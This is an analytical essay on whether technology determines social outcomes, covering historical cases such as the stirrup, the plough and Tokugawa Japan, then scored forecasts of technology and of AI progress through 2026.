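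The first test is whether a society had the usual signs of civilisation, such as stone monuments, roads and armies. This is circular, because having those things is what makes a society count as a civilisation. It is also hard to apply. Farmers in Neolithic England had no state, yet they built Silbury Hill, a mound about as large as the smallest of the three main pyramids at Giza. One archaeologist estimated that building it took at least as large a share of their resources as the space programme took of America's.

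Judging societies by their lasting art favours people who built in stone. In the second century the Kushans built a wooden tower in what is now Peshawar that may have been more than 120 metres tall, but lightning repeatedly set it on fire and nothing of it remains. A third test, how well a society treated its people, would rule out most ancient empires, and a fourth, whether it withstood its rivals, would leave mainly the winners.

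The fifth test, and the one Maas takes most seriously, is whether a society helped bring about the industrial revolution. Heilbroner held a related view when he limited determinism to market economies. But historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. If it was cheap coal, the important choices were about mining. If it was the exchange of ideas, the printing press mattered most. If it was a long period without invasion, several societies may have been on a workable path and had bad luck. Because each answer makes different societies relevant, Maas would include all of these societies and then decide how much weight to give each. He adds that older societies may be better for studying the effects of a single invention, because inventions came further apart.

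Anyone who counts Aztec temples as evidence for convergence must also count Inca cords as evidence against it. But Maas looked for surprising differences, much as Barnett and colleagues looked for similarities, so neither collection shows how common such cases are. To find out, researchers would have to choose a sample of societies without knowing how they had turned out.

The two collections may also be compatible. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe quoted the journalist Robert Wright's observation that the deeper archaeologists dig, the simpler the societies they usually find. Societies could become more complex nearly everywhere, but through different series of changes.

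### The stirrup and the plough

The best-known claim that a single device created a social order is about the stirrup. It comes from the historian Lynn White, who also wrote that a new device merely opens a door. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), White argued that stirrups reached the Franks in the early eighth century. A rider with stirrups could hold a lance under his arm and strike with the whole weight of a galloping horse. White believed that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel understood this, took land from the Church and gave it to men who would fight for him on horseback. Horses and armour were expensive, so these men needed estates to pay for them, and White argued that this arrangement led to feudalism.

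The historians Rodney Hilton and Peter Sawyer attacked this argument in 1963, and Bernard Bachrach did so at greater length in 1970. Archaeologists have found few stirrups in Frankish graves from Martel's time. His wars consisted largely of sieges and fighting on foot, and his grants of land had no clear connection with cavalry. Pictures suggest that holding the lance under the arm became common only around the end of the eleventh century, more than 300 years after Martel.

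Comparison with other societies weakens the claim that the stirrup caused feudalism just as much. Chinese riders had stirrups by the fourth century and Byzantine cavalry had them by about 600, but neither society developed Frankish feudalism as a result. White himself noted that the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups and went on fighting on foot.

The economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested a more modest claim on many more societies. The claim came from the economist Ester Boserup, who suggested in 1970 that the plough gave men an advantage in farming because guiding it and controlling the animals that pull it takes upper-body strength. Where people farmed with hoes, women did much of the field work. Boserup thought that people in plough societies came to see the home as a woman's natural place, and went on believing it after they had stopped farming.

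In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alesina and colleagues estimated what share of each country's population descends from plough users, using records of how more than 1,200 ethnic groups lived before industrialisation and the languages people speak today. After allowing for income and several features of the ancestral societies, they estimated that women's labour force participation in 2000, which averaged about 51 per cent across countries, was about 15 percentage points lower in a country where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than in one where nobody's had. The share of firms with a woman among the owners was also about 16 points lower.

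Plough societies might have had unequal gender roles for some other reason, and might even have adopted the plough because men already did the farming. Alesina and colleagues therefore compared places suited to different crops. Wheat, barley and rye need a lot of land prepared quickly, which makes a plough worthwhile, while sorghum and millet benefit less. The estimated effect was even larger in this comparison. They also studied the children of immigrants, who grew up under the same laws and in the same job market. Those whose families came from plough societies held less equal views about men and women.

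The comparison of crops is not decisive, because wheat-growing regions may have differed in other ways, such as having had states for longer. If the result is right, the plough had an effect that nobody intended and that lasted after people stopped farming. But an average difference of 15 points falls far short of determining the outcome. Swedes and Egyptians both descend largely from plough users, but in 2000 Swedish women were more than twice as likely as Egyptian women to be in the labour force.

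### Tokugawa Japan

Competition might force societies to become more alike even where a technology alone does not. Dafoe's main example is Japan. In the popular version of the story, from Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns in 1543, Japanese smiths copied them, and by 1600 Japanese armies were using them in huge numbers. Then the Tokugawa family unified the country, and the samurai went back to the sword.

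Specialists on Japan have shown that the story of the country giving up guns is greatly exaggerated. The Tokugawa government licensed gunsmiths and restricted who could own a gun, but lords kept guns in their armouries throughout the period. In a 2009 article, the historian David Howell described how common guns were in the countryside, where farmers used them against wild boar and deer. In some places villagers seem to have owned more guns than their lord did.

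The Japanese kept their guns but mostly stopped improving them. In 1850 many soldiers still had matchlocks, which European armies had abandoned about 150 years earlier. The main reason was probably peace, because after the government put down a rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries. This explanation supports Dafoe's mechanism better than the popular story does, because a country without military rivals had little reason to develop better weapons, even if nobody decided to renounce them.

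Japan was also partly open to the outside world. Dutch and Chinese merchants traded at Nagasaki, and from 1720 the government let in more European books. News of Britain's victory over China in the First Opium War (1839–1842) alarmed Japanese officials. In 1850 the domain of Saga, which helped to guard Nagasaki, followed a Dutch manual to build a furnace for casting iron cannon. Saga did this three years before Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships, which fits Dafoe's idea that governments imagine defeat and change course in advance.

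Perry returned with a larger fleet and obtained a treaty in March 1854. Rebels overthrew the Tokugawa government in 1868, and within about five years the new government had opened a railway and introduced conscription. Competition therefore limited how long Japan could go without modern weapons, but Japan still went two centuries, or about eight generations, without them.

The same pressure also affected countries differently. China had faced British gunboats more than a decade before Perry reached Japan, but in 1877 Chinese officials bought the country's first commercial railway and tore it up. A determinist can point out that China lost a war to Japan in 1895.

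### Rivalry and the speed of adoption

Judging how much competition between states usually matters requires evidence from many countries. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied the spread of twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They reasoned that industries which stand to lose from a new technology will press the government to block it, and that a government afraid of foreign rivals is more likely to refuse. They therefore expected countries to adopt technology faster when power is spread more evenly among states.

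They measured the concentration of power with a standard index,

C = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)],

where n is the number of states and πᵢ is state i's share of the world's power resources (its population, armed forces and heavy industry). The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. In a world of 100 states, it would be 0.30 if ten of them held a tenth each, and 0.70 if two of them held half each. Between 1820 and 2008 the real figure stayed between 0.22 and 0.42.

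Milner and Solstad estimated that when the concentration index falls from 0.28 to 0.24, a fairly ordinary change, the use of new technologies per person grows by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26 per cent, or 72 per cent over ten years instead of 52 per cent. Changes in concentration helped predict later adoption, but not the reverse. The link was about a fifth stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign enemy.

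Swedish railways illustrate how a military threat might lead a state to adopt a technology it had resisted. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament had refused to pay for railways, and private attempts to build them had failed. Large landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War began in October 1853, and parliament soon agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Swedes had known for years that trains could carry troops, so parliament changed its mind because the danger had grown. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on railways.

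The statistical evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. Milner and Solstad had more than 80,000 observations, but the concentration of power is the same for every country in a given year, so in effect they had only 188 observations of it, one per year. Any other global change with similar timing could have produced the same pattern. When they used one observation per year and controlled for the spread of democracy, the estimated effect shrank by about a third.

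They also found no link between the concentration of power and the invention of these twenty technologies. Their results therefore support the claim that rivalry speeds up adoption, but provide little evidence about which technologies people invent or which institutions survive. Adoption grows by more than 4 per cent a year at average levels of rivalry, and only about 1.3 points faster when rivalry is stronger, so countries probably have many other reasons to adopt technology, such as wanting cheaper transport.

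### Technologies that people refused

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can hold back a technology only if it has good substitutes or its rewards come slowly. Human cloning fits this claim but is a weak test of it. Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people. A cloned child would take about twenty years to grow up, so no government had to fear falling behind. But the bans were also easy to keep because few people wanted a clone and the method usually failed. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

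Countries could refuse nuclear power because it had substitutes, but that doesn't explain which countries refused it. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Italy, which also had to import most of its fuel, closed all its reactors after a referendum in 1987. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf and then voted in 1978, by about 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, not to switch it on.

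The printing press is harder to reconcile with the claim. Barnett and colleagues mention that Catholic monarchies tried to control it and failed to stop Protestantism. But Muslims in the Ottoman Empire printed almost nothing in Arabic script until 1729, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, even though Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the 1490s. Historians disagree about whether the sultans prevented it or readers preferred manuscripts. Either way, copying by hand was a poor substitute for anyone who wanted a thousand books. The claim may still hold if the benefits of printing came slowly, but they changed European politics within a lifetime.

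Nuclear weapons, which have no substitute, are the most important test. Barnett and colleagues treat them as a failure of restraint, but governments have voluntarily cancelled dozens of nuclear weapons programmes, according to an essay on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law. Sweden worked towards a bomb but gave up in the 1960s. South Africa built six and had dismantled them by the early 1990s.

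A determinist can reasonably answer that many countries without the bomb had American protection as a substitute, and that South Africa faced fewer threats by the time it disarmed. But an alliance is a political arrangement, so on this account the spread of the bomb depended on diplomacy as well as on what the bomb could do. Even rivals can share an interest in restraint. Milner and Solstad note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology during the Cold War.

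The physics of the bomb allows a world with nine nuclear states or one with forty. One reckless owner could cause a catastrophe in either, but the two worlds are very different in most other ways.

The Verfassungsblog essay lists other strategically promising technologies that governments delayed or abandoned, including radiological weapons, weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet internet. The aircraft clearly fit the claim about substitutes. The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered bomber in 1961, after spending about a billion dollars over fifteen years, partly because missiles could do the same job.

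The Soviet internet fits less well. In the 1960s the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a network to connect factories and planners across the country. The network had no close substitute, and the Americans were soon building a network of their own. The plan failed largely because ministries fought over who would control it, though its benefits would also have taken years to arrive.

These cases suggest that substitutes and slow rewards make restraint easier, but that politics often decides whether it happens. None of them shows rivals all turning down a quick, overwhelming and unique advantage that each could have had. But very few technologies have offered such an advantage, so the form of the claim that Barnett and colleagues need for their argument about AI has hardly been tested.

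## How well technologies and their social effects have been predicted

We can check an old forecast by asking whether the technology became able to do what the forecaster said, whether it did so on time, and whether it changed society as predicted. Forecasters often get one of these right and the others wrong. In 1964 the American telephone company AT&T showed a video telephone at the New York World's Fair. It was right that people would one day see each other as they talked. It also expected customers to be using about a million sets by 1980, but hardly anyone wanted one, and the company gave up in the 1970s. Video calls became ordinary decades later, and the COVID-19 pandemic was a large part of the reason they changed office life.

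### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with experience in science and industry grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that a 1 meant a remarkable prediction that came true, 2 a good one that came true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong and 5 absurd. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred passed.

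This rule was fairly strict. Seven 2s and one 3 average 2.125, so one doubtful judge could block a forecast that the other seven accepted. The grade "not yet" also did not distinguish a forecaster who was right about what a technology would do but too early about the date from one whose technology may never come.

The judges gave their best grades to predictions of cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. They gave some of their worst to predictions of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap, reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles.

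Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including transport, health, materials and defence. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with no more than 50 per cent in any other field. He attributed the difference to sustained trends in components, which became more capable and cheaper. More people could then afford to experiment with them, which led to further improvements.

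That is encouraging for anyone who extrapolates curves as Kurzweil did, but a forecaster in 1967 also had to know which curves would last. Aircraft had been getting faster for sixty years, yet most airliners today fly no faster than the jets of the 1960s. The economist John Kay (1998) made a similar point about Kahn and Wiener's book in *The future is not what it used to be*. He argued that projecting the pace of 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in transport, materials and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. Engineers could also have forecast a technology correctly and been wrong about its use. Kay noted that automated grocery shops had become technically feasible but people did not want them.

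Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that a responsible expert could be found to call each innovation very likely, and that they would agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Suppose they gave every item a 90 per cent chance. The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where an outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. With 45 successes in a hundred, theirs would be

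0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × (0.9)² = 0.45.

Someone who knew nothing and gave every item a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, though that is hard to reconcile with a list of things they called "very likely".

### Weapons for 2020

Military forecasters seem to have done much better. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a number of writers forecast how armies would fight by 2020, covering drones, guns, missiles and electronic warfare. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, scored these forecasts and found them quite accurate by several measures. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, put their accuracy at 76 per cent or better, depending on what counts as accurate.

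Part of the explanation may be that armies acquire weapons slowly. Kott wrote for the website War on the Rocks that a major weapons programme commonly takes about two decades to go from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science. Much of what soldiers would carry in 2020 was therefore already in laboratories in 1995. The American Predator drone first flew in 1994, so a writer who expected drones to matter needed only to believe that an existing machine would improve, whereas nobody had yet put a human into hibernation in 1967.

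The two percentages are not directly comparable, because different judges applied different standards to differently worded claims. The higher one is also weak evidence that writers could foresee wars, since a writer could predict every drone and missile correctly without knowing who would use them against whom.

### Vague wording and selected forecasts

Albright's judges agreed most about precise forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts, and least about vague ones, such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". New exercises are invented nearly every year, so a generous judge could hardly mark that forecast wrong.

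Vague wording usually raises a forecaster's score. If 20 of 100 forecasts are so vague that they can't fail, and the forecaster gets 30 per cent of the other 80 right, the total is 20 + 24 = 44. The forecaster will seem to be right nearly half the time, but was right only 30 per cent of the time on forecasts that could have failed.

A hit rate is also hard to judge without a comparison. Muehlhauser points out that no one asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same hundred innovations were, so it is unclear whether 45 per cent was impressive or something any well-read engineer could have managed.

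The result also depends on which forecasts are chosen and who judges them. Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and declared 78 per cent of them fully correct. In 2022, the programmer and writer Dan Luu reviewed predictions by several futurists, including Kurzweil, and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong. Sceptics can do badly too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the predictions of Zitron, a prominent critic who said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025 and by 30 per cent in the first half of 2026.

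AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers only the "loudest" public predictions about AI, which tend to be bold. Five had come due by August 2026, and one of them, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. The four misses were that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five forecasts are too few to prove much, and three of the misses were about work. A list with more questions about mathematics and fewer about employment would probably have produced a higher score.

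### Scores for social effects

The historian George Wise is one of the very few people who have scored forecasts of what technology would do to society. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), he compared predictions Americans made in those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself.

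Social effects are harder to predict than technologies partly because more steps have to go as forecast. A forecast that cheap aircraft will empty the cities is right only if aircraft become cheap and people then respond by leaving. If each step has a 60 per cent chance, the forecast has a 36 per cent chance of being right. The second step also depends on human behaviour, about which the forecaster may have no special knowledge.

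Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to the accuracy of predictions, and that expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. People who predicted that things would stay the same were no more or less accurate than people who predicted change.

Few scholars have checked predictions of social effects, which are harder to judge than predictions of technologies. A judge can look up whether satellites broadcast to homes in 2000, but deciding whether television weakened family life requires a measure of family life and some idea of what would have happened to it without television. There is therefore little evidence on whether social effects are harder to predict than technologies, though what exists suggests that they are.

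### Vinge's dates

I. J. Good, from whom Vinge took the idea of runaway machine intelligence that underlies his singularity, thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge's own forecast has done better so far. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, but someone who thought it would never arrive would have been right about that too. The 2030 limit is about four years away.

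Vinge based his dates on steady progress in computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Others there thought single nerve cells might do so much computing that machines were short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge said that if the second group was right, he would expect hardware performance to begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". Something like that levelling off did happen, as processor clock speeds stopped rising much around 2005. But manufacturers went on fitting more transistors onto each chip, and researchers found ways to use many chips together, so the computing power available for AI kept growing.

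He was less accurate about the route. He thought that amplifying human intelligence, through networks and better links between people and computers, would very likely be much easier than pure AI. The most capable systems of 2026 are instead AI models, which engineers train on huge amounts of data and then on tasks with checkable answers.

By late 2026 AI systems are far better than nearly all people at some kinds of intellectual work. In September OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and by October AI had settled hundreds of other open problems. The systems are weaker at judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports new tests of public models by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. In one test, models had to design new evaluations for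 METR's staff, who found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Vinge's event has therefore not clearly happened, despite what Altman and Clark may have said about the singularity having begun. His wording does not cover a machine that does original mathematics but cannot design a useful test, because he wrote of "greater-than-human intelligence" as if a machine would either have it or not. If AI stays superhuman in some subjects and mediocre in others until 2030, people will be able to argue about whether he was right.

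### Do forecasters choose dates they will live to see?

A common reason to distrust such dates is that they suit the people who give them. In 1993, Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, looked at colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates tended to fall around the time each colleague would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly later generalized this into the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, which says that forecasters place a hoped-for technology at the latest date still within their own lifetimes.

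Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea in 2012 on 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, taken from a database of 257 statements about AI. They compared each date with the forecaster's life expectancy. The dates were scattered from decades before the forecasters' expected deaths to decades after, rather than bunched just before them, as the law would imply. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the forecaster's age.

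A looser version of the law, that most people expect the technology before they die, is nearly empty. A thirty-year-old who expects something in twenty years satisfies it, even if there are good reasons for that date. Vinge was 48 when he gave his dates and would have been 85 for most of 2030, but he died in 2024. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045.

The habit of saying "about twenty years" is more worrying than the supposed wish for immortality, because it suggests that many of the dates came from convention and that a large collection of them contains less information than its size implies. Twenty years is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few will remember to check. Vinge at least stated a basis for his range and gave a latest date.

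### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Since 2024, organisations have asked precise questions about AI and recorded the answers, which avoids much of the trouble with vague wording. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of these forecasts with the results. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, includes his own forecasts. The table also draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events).

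| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks, measured by the time a person needs, that AI completes 80% of the time | Medians of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by early May 2026 |
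| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks people do with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
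| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | None by October 2026, in Todd's judgement |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months mostly happened in six to 18 months. He and AI Forecast Ledger reached very different conclusions largely because the ledger tracks people who make headlines, whose predictions are scored against their deadlines, whereas Todd includes the much larger number of people who expected less progress.

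Most forecasters correctly predicted that machines would solve major open problems in mathematics, but the date they expected was almost thirty years too late. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given only a 7 per cent chance of this happening by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Forecasters could predict that somebody would find a proof without knowing the proof themselves, so Popper's argument did not rule out foreseeing this. They underestimated how far the existing methods would go.

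Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the old trend. He also misread scores near the bottom of a scale. When progress multiplies a low score, going from 2 to 4 per cent is the same step as going from 10 to 20, so a forecaster who adds two points each time will have forecasts that are far too low within a few steps.

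The seven rows of the table are related. If AI in general sped up, anyone who had expected it not to would miss most of them in the same direction. If progress had been slower that year, the same people could have looked too optimistic. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks several forecasters' dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task people can. The dates moved closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025, and closer again in early 2026. Forecasters should revise their dates in response to news, but swings like these suggest that they give the latest year a lot of weight.

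One of the boldest scenarios has been fairly accurate so far. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a path to superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised that to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, progress that the scenario expected to take two years would take about three. The result depends partly on the averaging method, since counting every prediction separately, instead of first grouping them by type, had given 75 per cent from the start. The scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's figures.

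All of this is about the near future, and the early part of *AI 2027* was the least unusual. For the longer term, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming that condition is met, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039, and superforecasters said 2047.

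People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. An 80 per cent chance that it ever happens, multiplied by a 50 per cent chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, gives only about 40 per cent by 2050. The chance by 2039 is about 20 per cent. On these numbers, the outcome would probably surprise Vinge. But the survey closed in May 2026, four months before the Navier–Stokes result, and the panel's forecast for the end of that year had nearly come true while the survey was still open. Since the panel underestimated eight months of progress, its forecast for the next twenty-four years may be unreliable too. That forecast may not be too late, however, because the definition requires AI to master every such occupation, and the last few could take much longer than the rest.

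### A trend that changed slope

In November 2026 OpenAI published a series of measurements that shows how a well-behaved trend can mislead a forecaster. Engineers first train a language model to guess the next fragment of a text, a stage called pretraining. Its "loss", or log-perplexity, measures how badly it guesses:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

where N is the number of fragments and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. OpenAI gave the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same sample of its own computer code.

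In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. By the formula, the probability that a typical model gave to the correct fragment rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 17 per cent a year in the second.

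The first line was smooth and showed no sign that the rate would change. Someone who extended it in February would have expected a fall of about 0.017 over the next nine months. At the new rate the fall was about 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

One possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the default explanation should instead be that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the slope should fall again once the company has caught up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits gw's explanation. The sample of code was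 small, and Mowshowitz also reports a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord that the shape of the graph may result from how OpenAI measured it.

The equivalent curve for Anthropic, published in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), adds a little evidence. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less obviously than OpenAI's. METR puts OpenAI's speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted. If both companies sped up, one company's mistakes can't fully explain the pattern.

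A forecaster who had foreseen the bend would still not have known what the models could do. GPT-5.2 was far better than GPT-4 despite their similar loss, because later stages of training had improved, and Kaplan points out that loss leaves those stages out. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four broader measures of ability. The trend was best described by one line for ordinary models and another, two to three times steeper, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Two smooth trends in the same field thus changed slope within about two years of each other, apparently for different reasons.

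### Adoption, jobs and profits

Work and business changed much less than test scores did. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 per cent used it every day. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 37 per cent of companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown.

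Neither survey measures how much AI people could put to good use. A lawyer who uses a chatbot twice a year and one who uses it for half the work on each case may both say they use AI at work. A company may also save money with AI but lose the gain when competitors cut their prices. Still, if AI had transformed most firms, presumably more than 37 per cent of them would have noticed an effect.

The figures for jobs are harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

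The researchers say only that AI is a possible cause. The timing counts against it being the main cause. April 2023 was five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few employers had reorganised anything around AI. It also followed a year of steep rises in interest rates and a burst of hiring by technology companies during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also assumes that the old trend would have continued, and the same assumption failed for OpenAI's loss. A better test would be whether hiring fell most in the occupations that use AI most, and whether it fell further after AI agents became much more capable in 2026.

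People who see AI as a normal technology predicted roughly this combination of fast-improving methods and institutions that take decades to adapt. They can fairly count the profit figures in their favor, but most forecasters expected the same thing without sharing their view. Todd, for example, who thought AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while.

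Vinge expected some signs in advance, as automation replaced higher and higher-level jobs and "true technological unemployment" finally arrived. A shortage of new white-collar jobs could be the start of this or could be unrelated. He also thought the decisive event would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who caused it. If so, employment statistics might look fairly ordinary until shortly before the event, so ordinary statistics in 2026 are only weak evidence against him.

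A rough calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose someone starts out undecided between the two views, and thinks economic figures this modest had an 80 per cent chance on the normal view and a 60 per cent chance on Vinge's. The figures should raise that person's confidence in the normal view only from 50 to 57 per cent. If the person also thinks that progress in mathematics as fast as 2026's had a 30 per cent chance on the normal view and a 50 per cent chance on Vinge's, that confidence should then fall to 44 per cent. Other people would choose other numbers, but they will also end up close to where they began unless they think what has happened was nearly impossible on one of the views.

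Figures from inside AI companies could provide an earlier test of the two views, because Narayanan makes an exception for a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, and Vinge's forecast depends on one. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study in November 2026 found AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If the speedup stayed at twofold, the same discoveries would arrive earlier, with ten years of work taking five. If each improvement in AI increased the speedup, to fourfold and then eightfold, that would count strongly against the normal view, even if hospitals and law firms had barely changed. A speedup that stayed near twofold until 2030 would instead count strongly against Vinge's forecast.

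## Whether choices and forecasts change the outcome

Judges who score old forecasts assume that the forecaster had no effect on the outcome. That assumption holds for eclipses, but people act on forecasts about technology, and some of the people who now predict the course of AI also decide what their companies build.

### Four things a choice can change

Choices can change whether a technology ever comes, when it comes, which other technologies people have by then, and who controls it. Barnett and colleagues believe that full automation is coming whatever anybody does, and write that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start. This leaves out choices about which technologies come first and who controls them. Even a proof that a technology must come eventually would not establish when it would come, what would come before it, or who would own it.

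After chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in 1938, somebody was probably going to build an atomic bomb. The United States tested the first one in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. If the bomb had been ready a year earlier, the Allies might have used it in Europe, and if Germany's small project had succeeded first, the war might have ended differently. The order in which the weapons and their safeguards arrived also mattered. By the late 1950s, some of the American soldiers who held nuclear weapons could have fired them without the president's permission, and engineers did not fit coded locks to the weapons until the 1960s.

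Cicero records an ancient argument for fatalism, called the "idle argument" because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. According to the argument, a sick man is going to either recover or die, and whichever is going to happen will happen whether or not he calls a doctor, so calling one is pointless.

The standard reply comes from Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC who believed that fate settles everything. He argued that some events are fated together. A sick man may be going to recover because he is going to call a doctor. Similarly, it may be true that Milo will wrestle at Olympia, but it can't be true that he will wrestle there whether or not he has an opponent. The mistake is to infer from "this will happen" that "this would happen whatever anyone did". Even if full automation is certain to come, that may be only because thousands of engineers are certain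 to take jobs building it.

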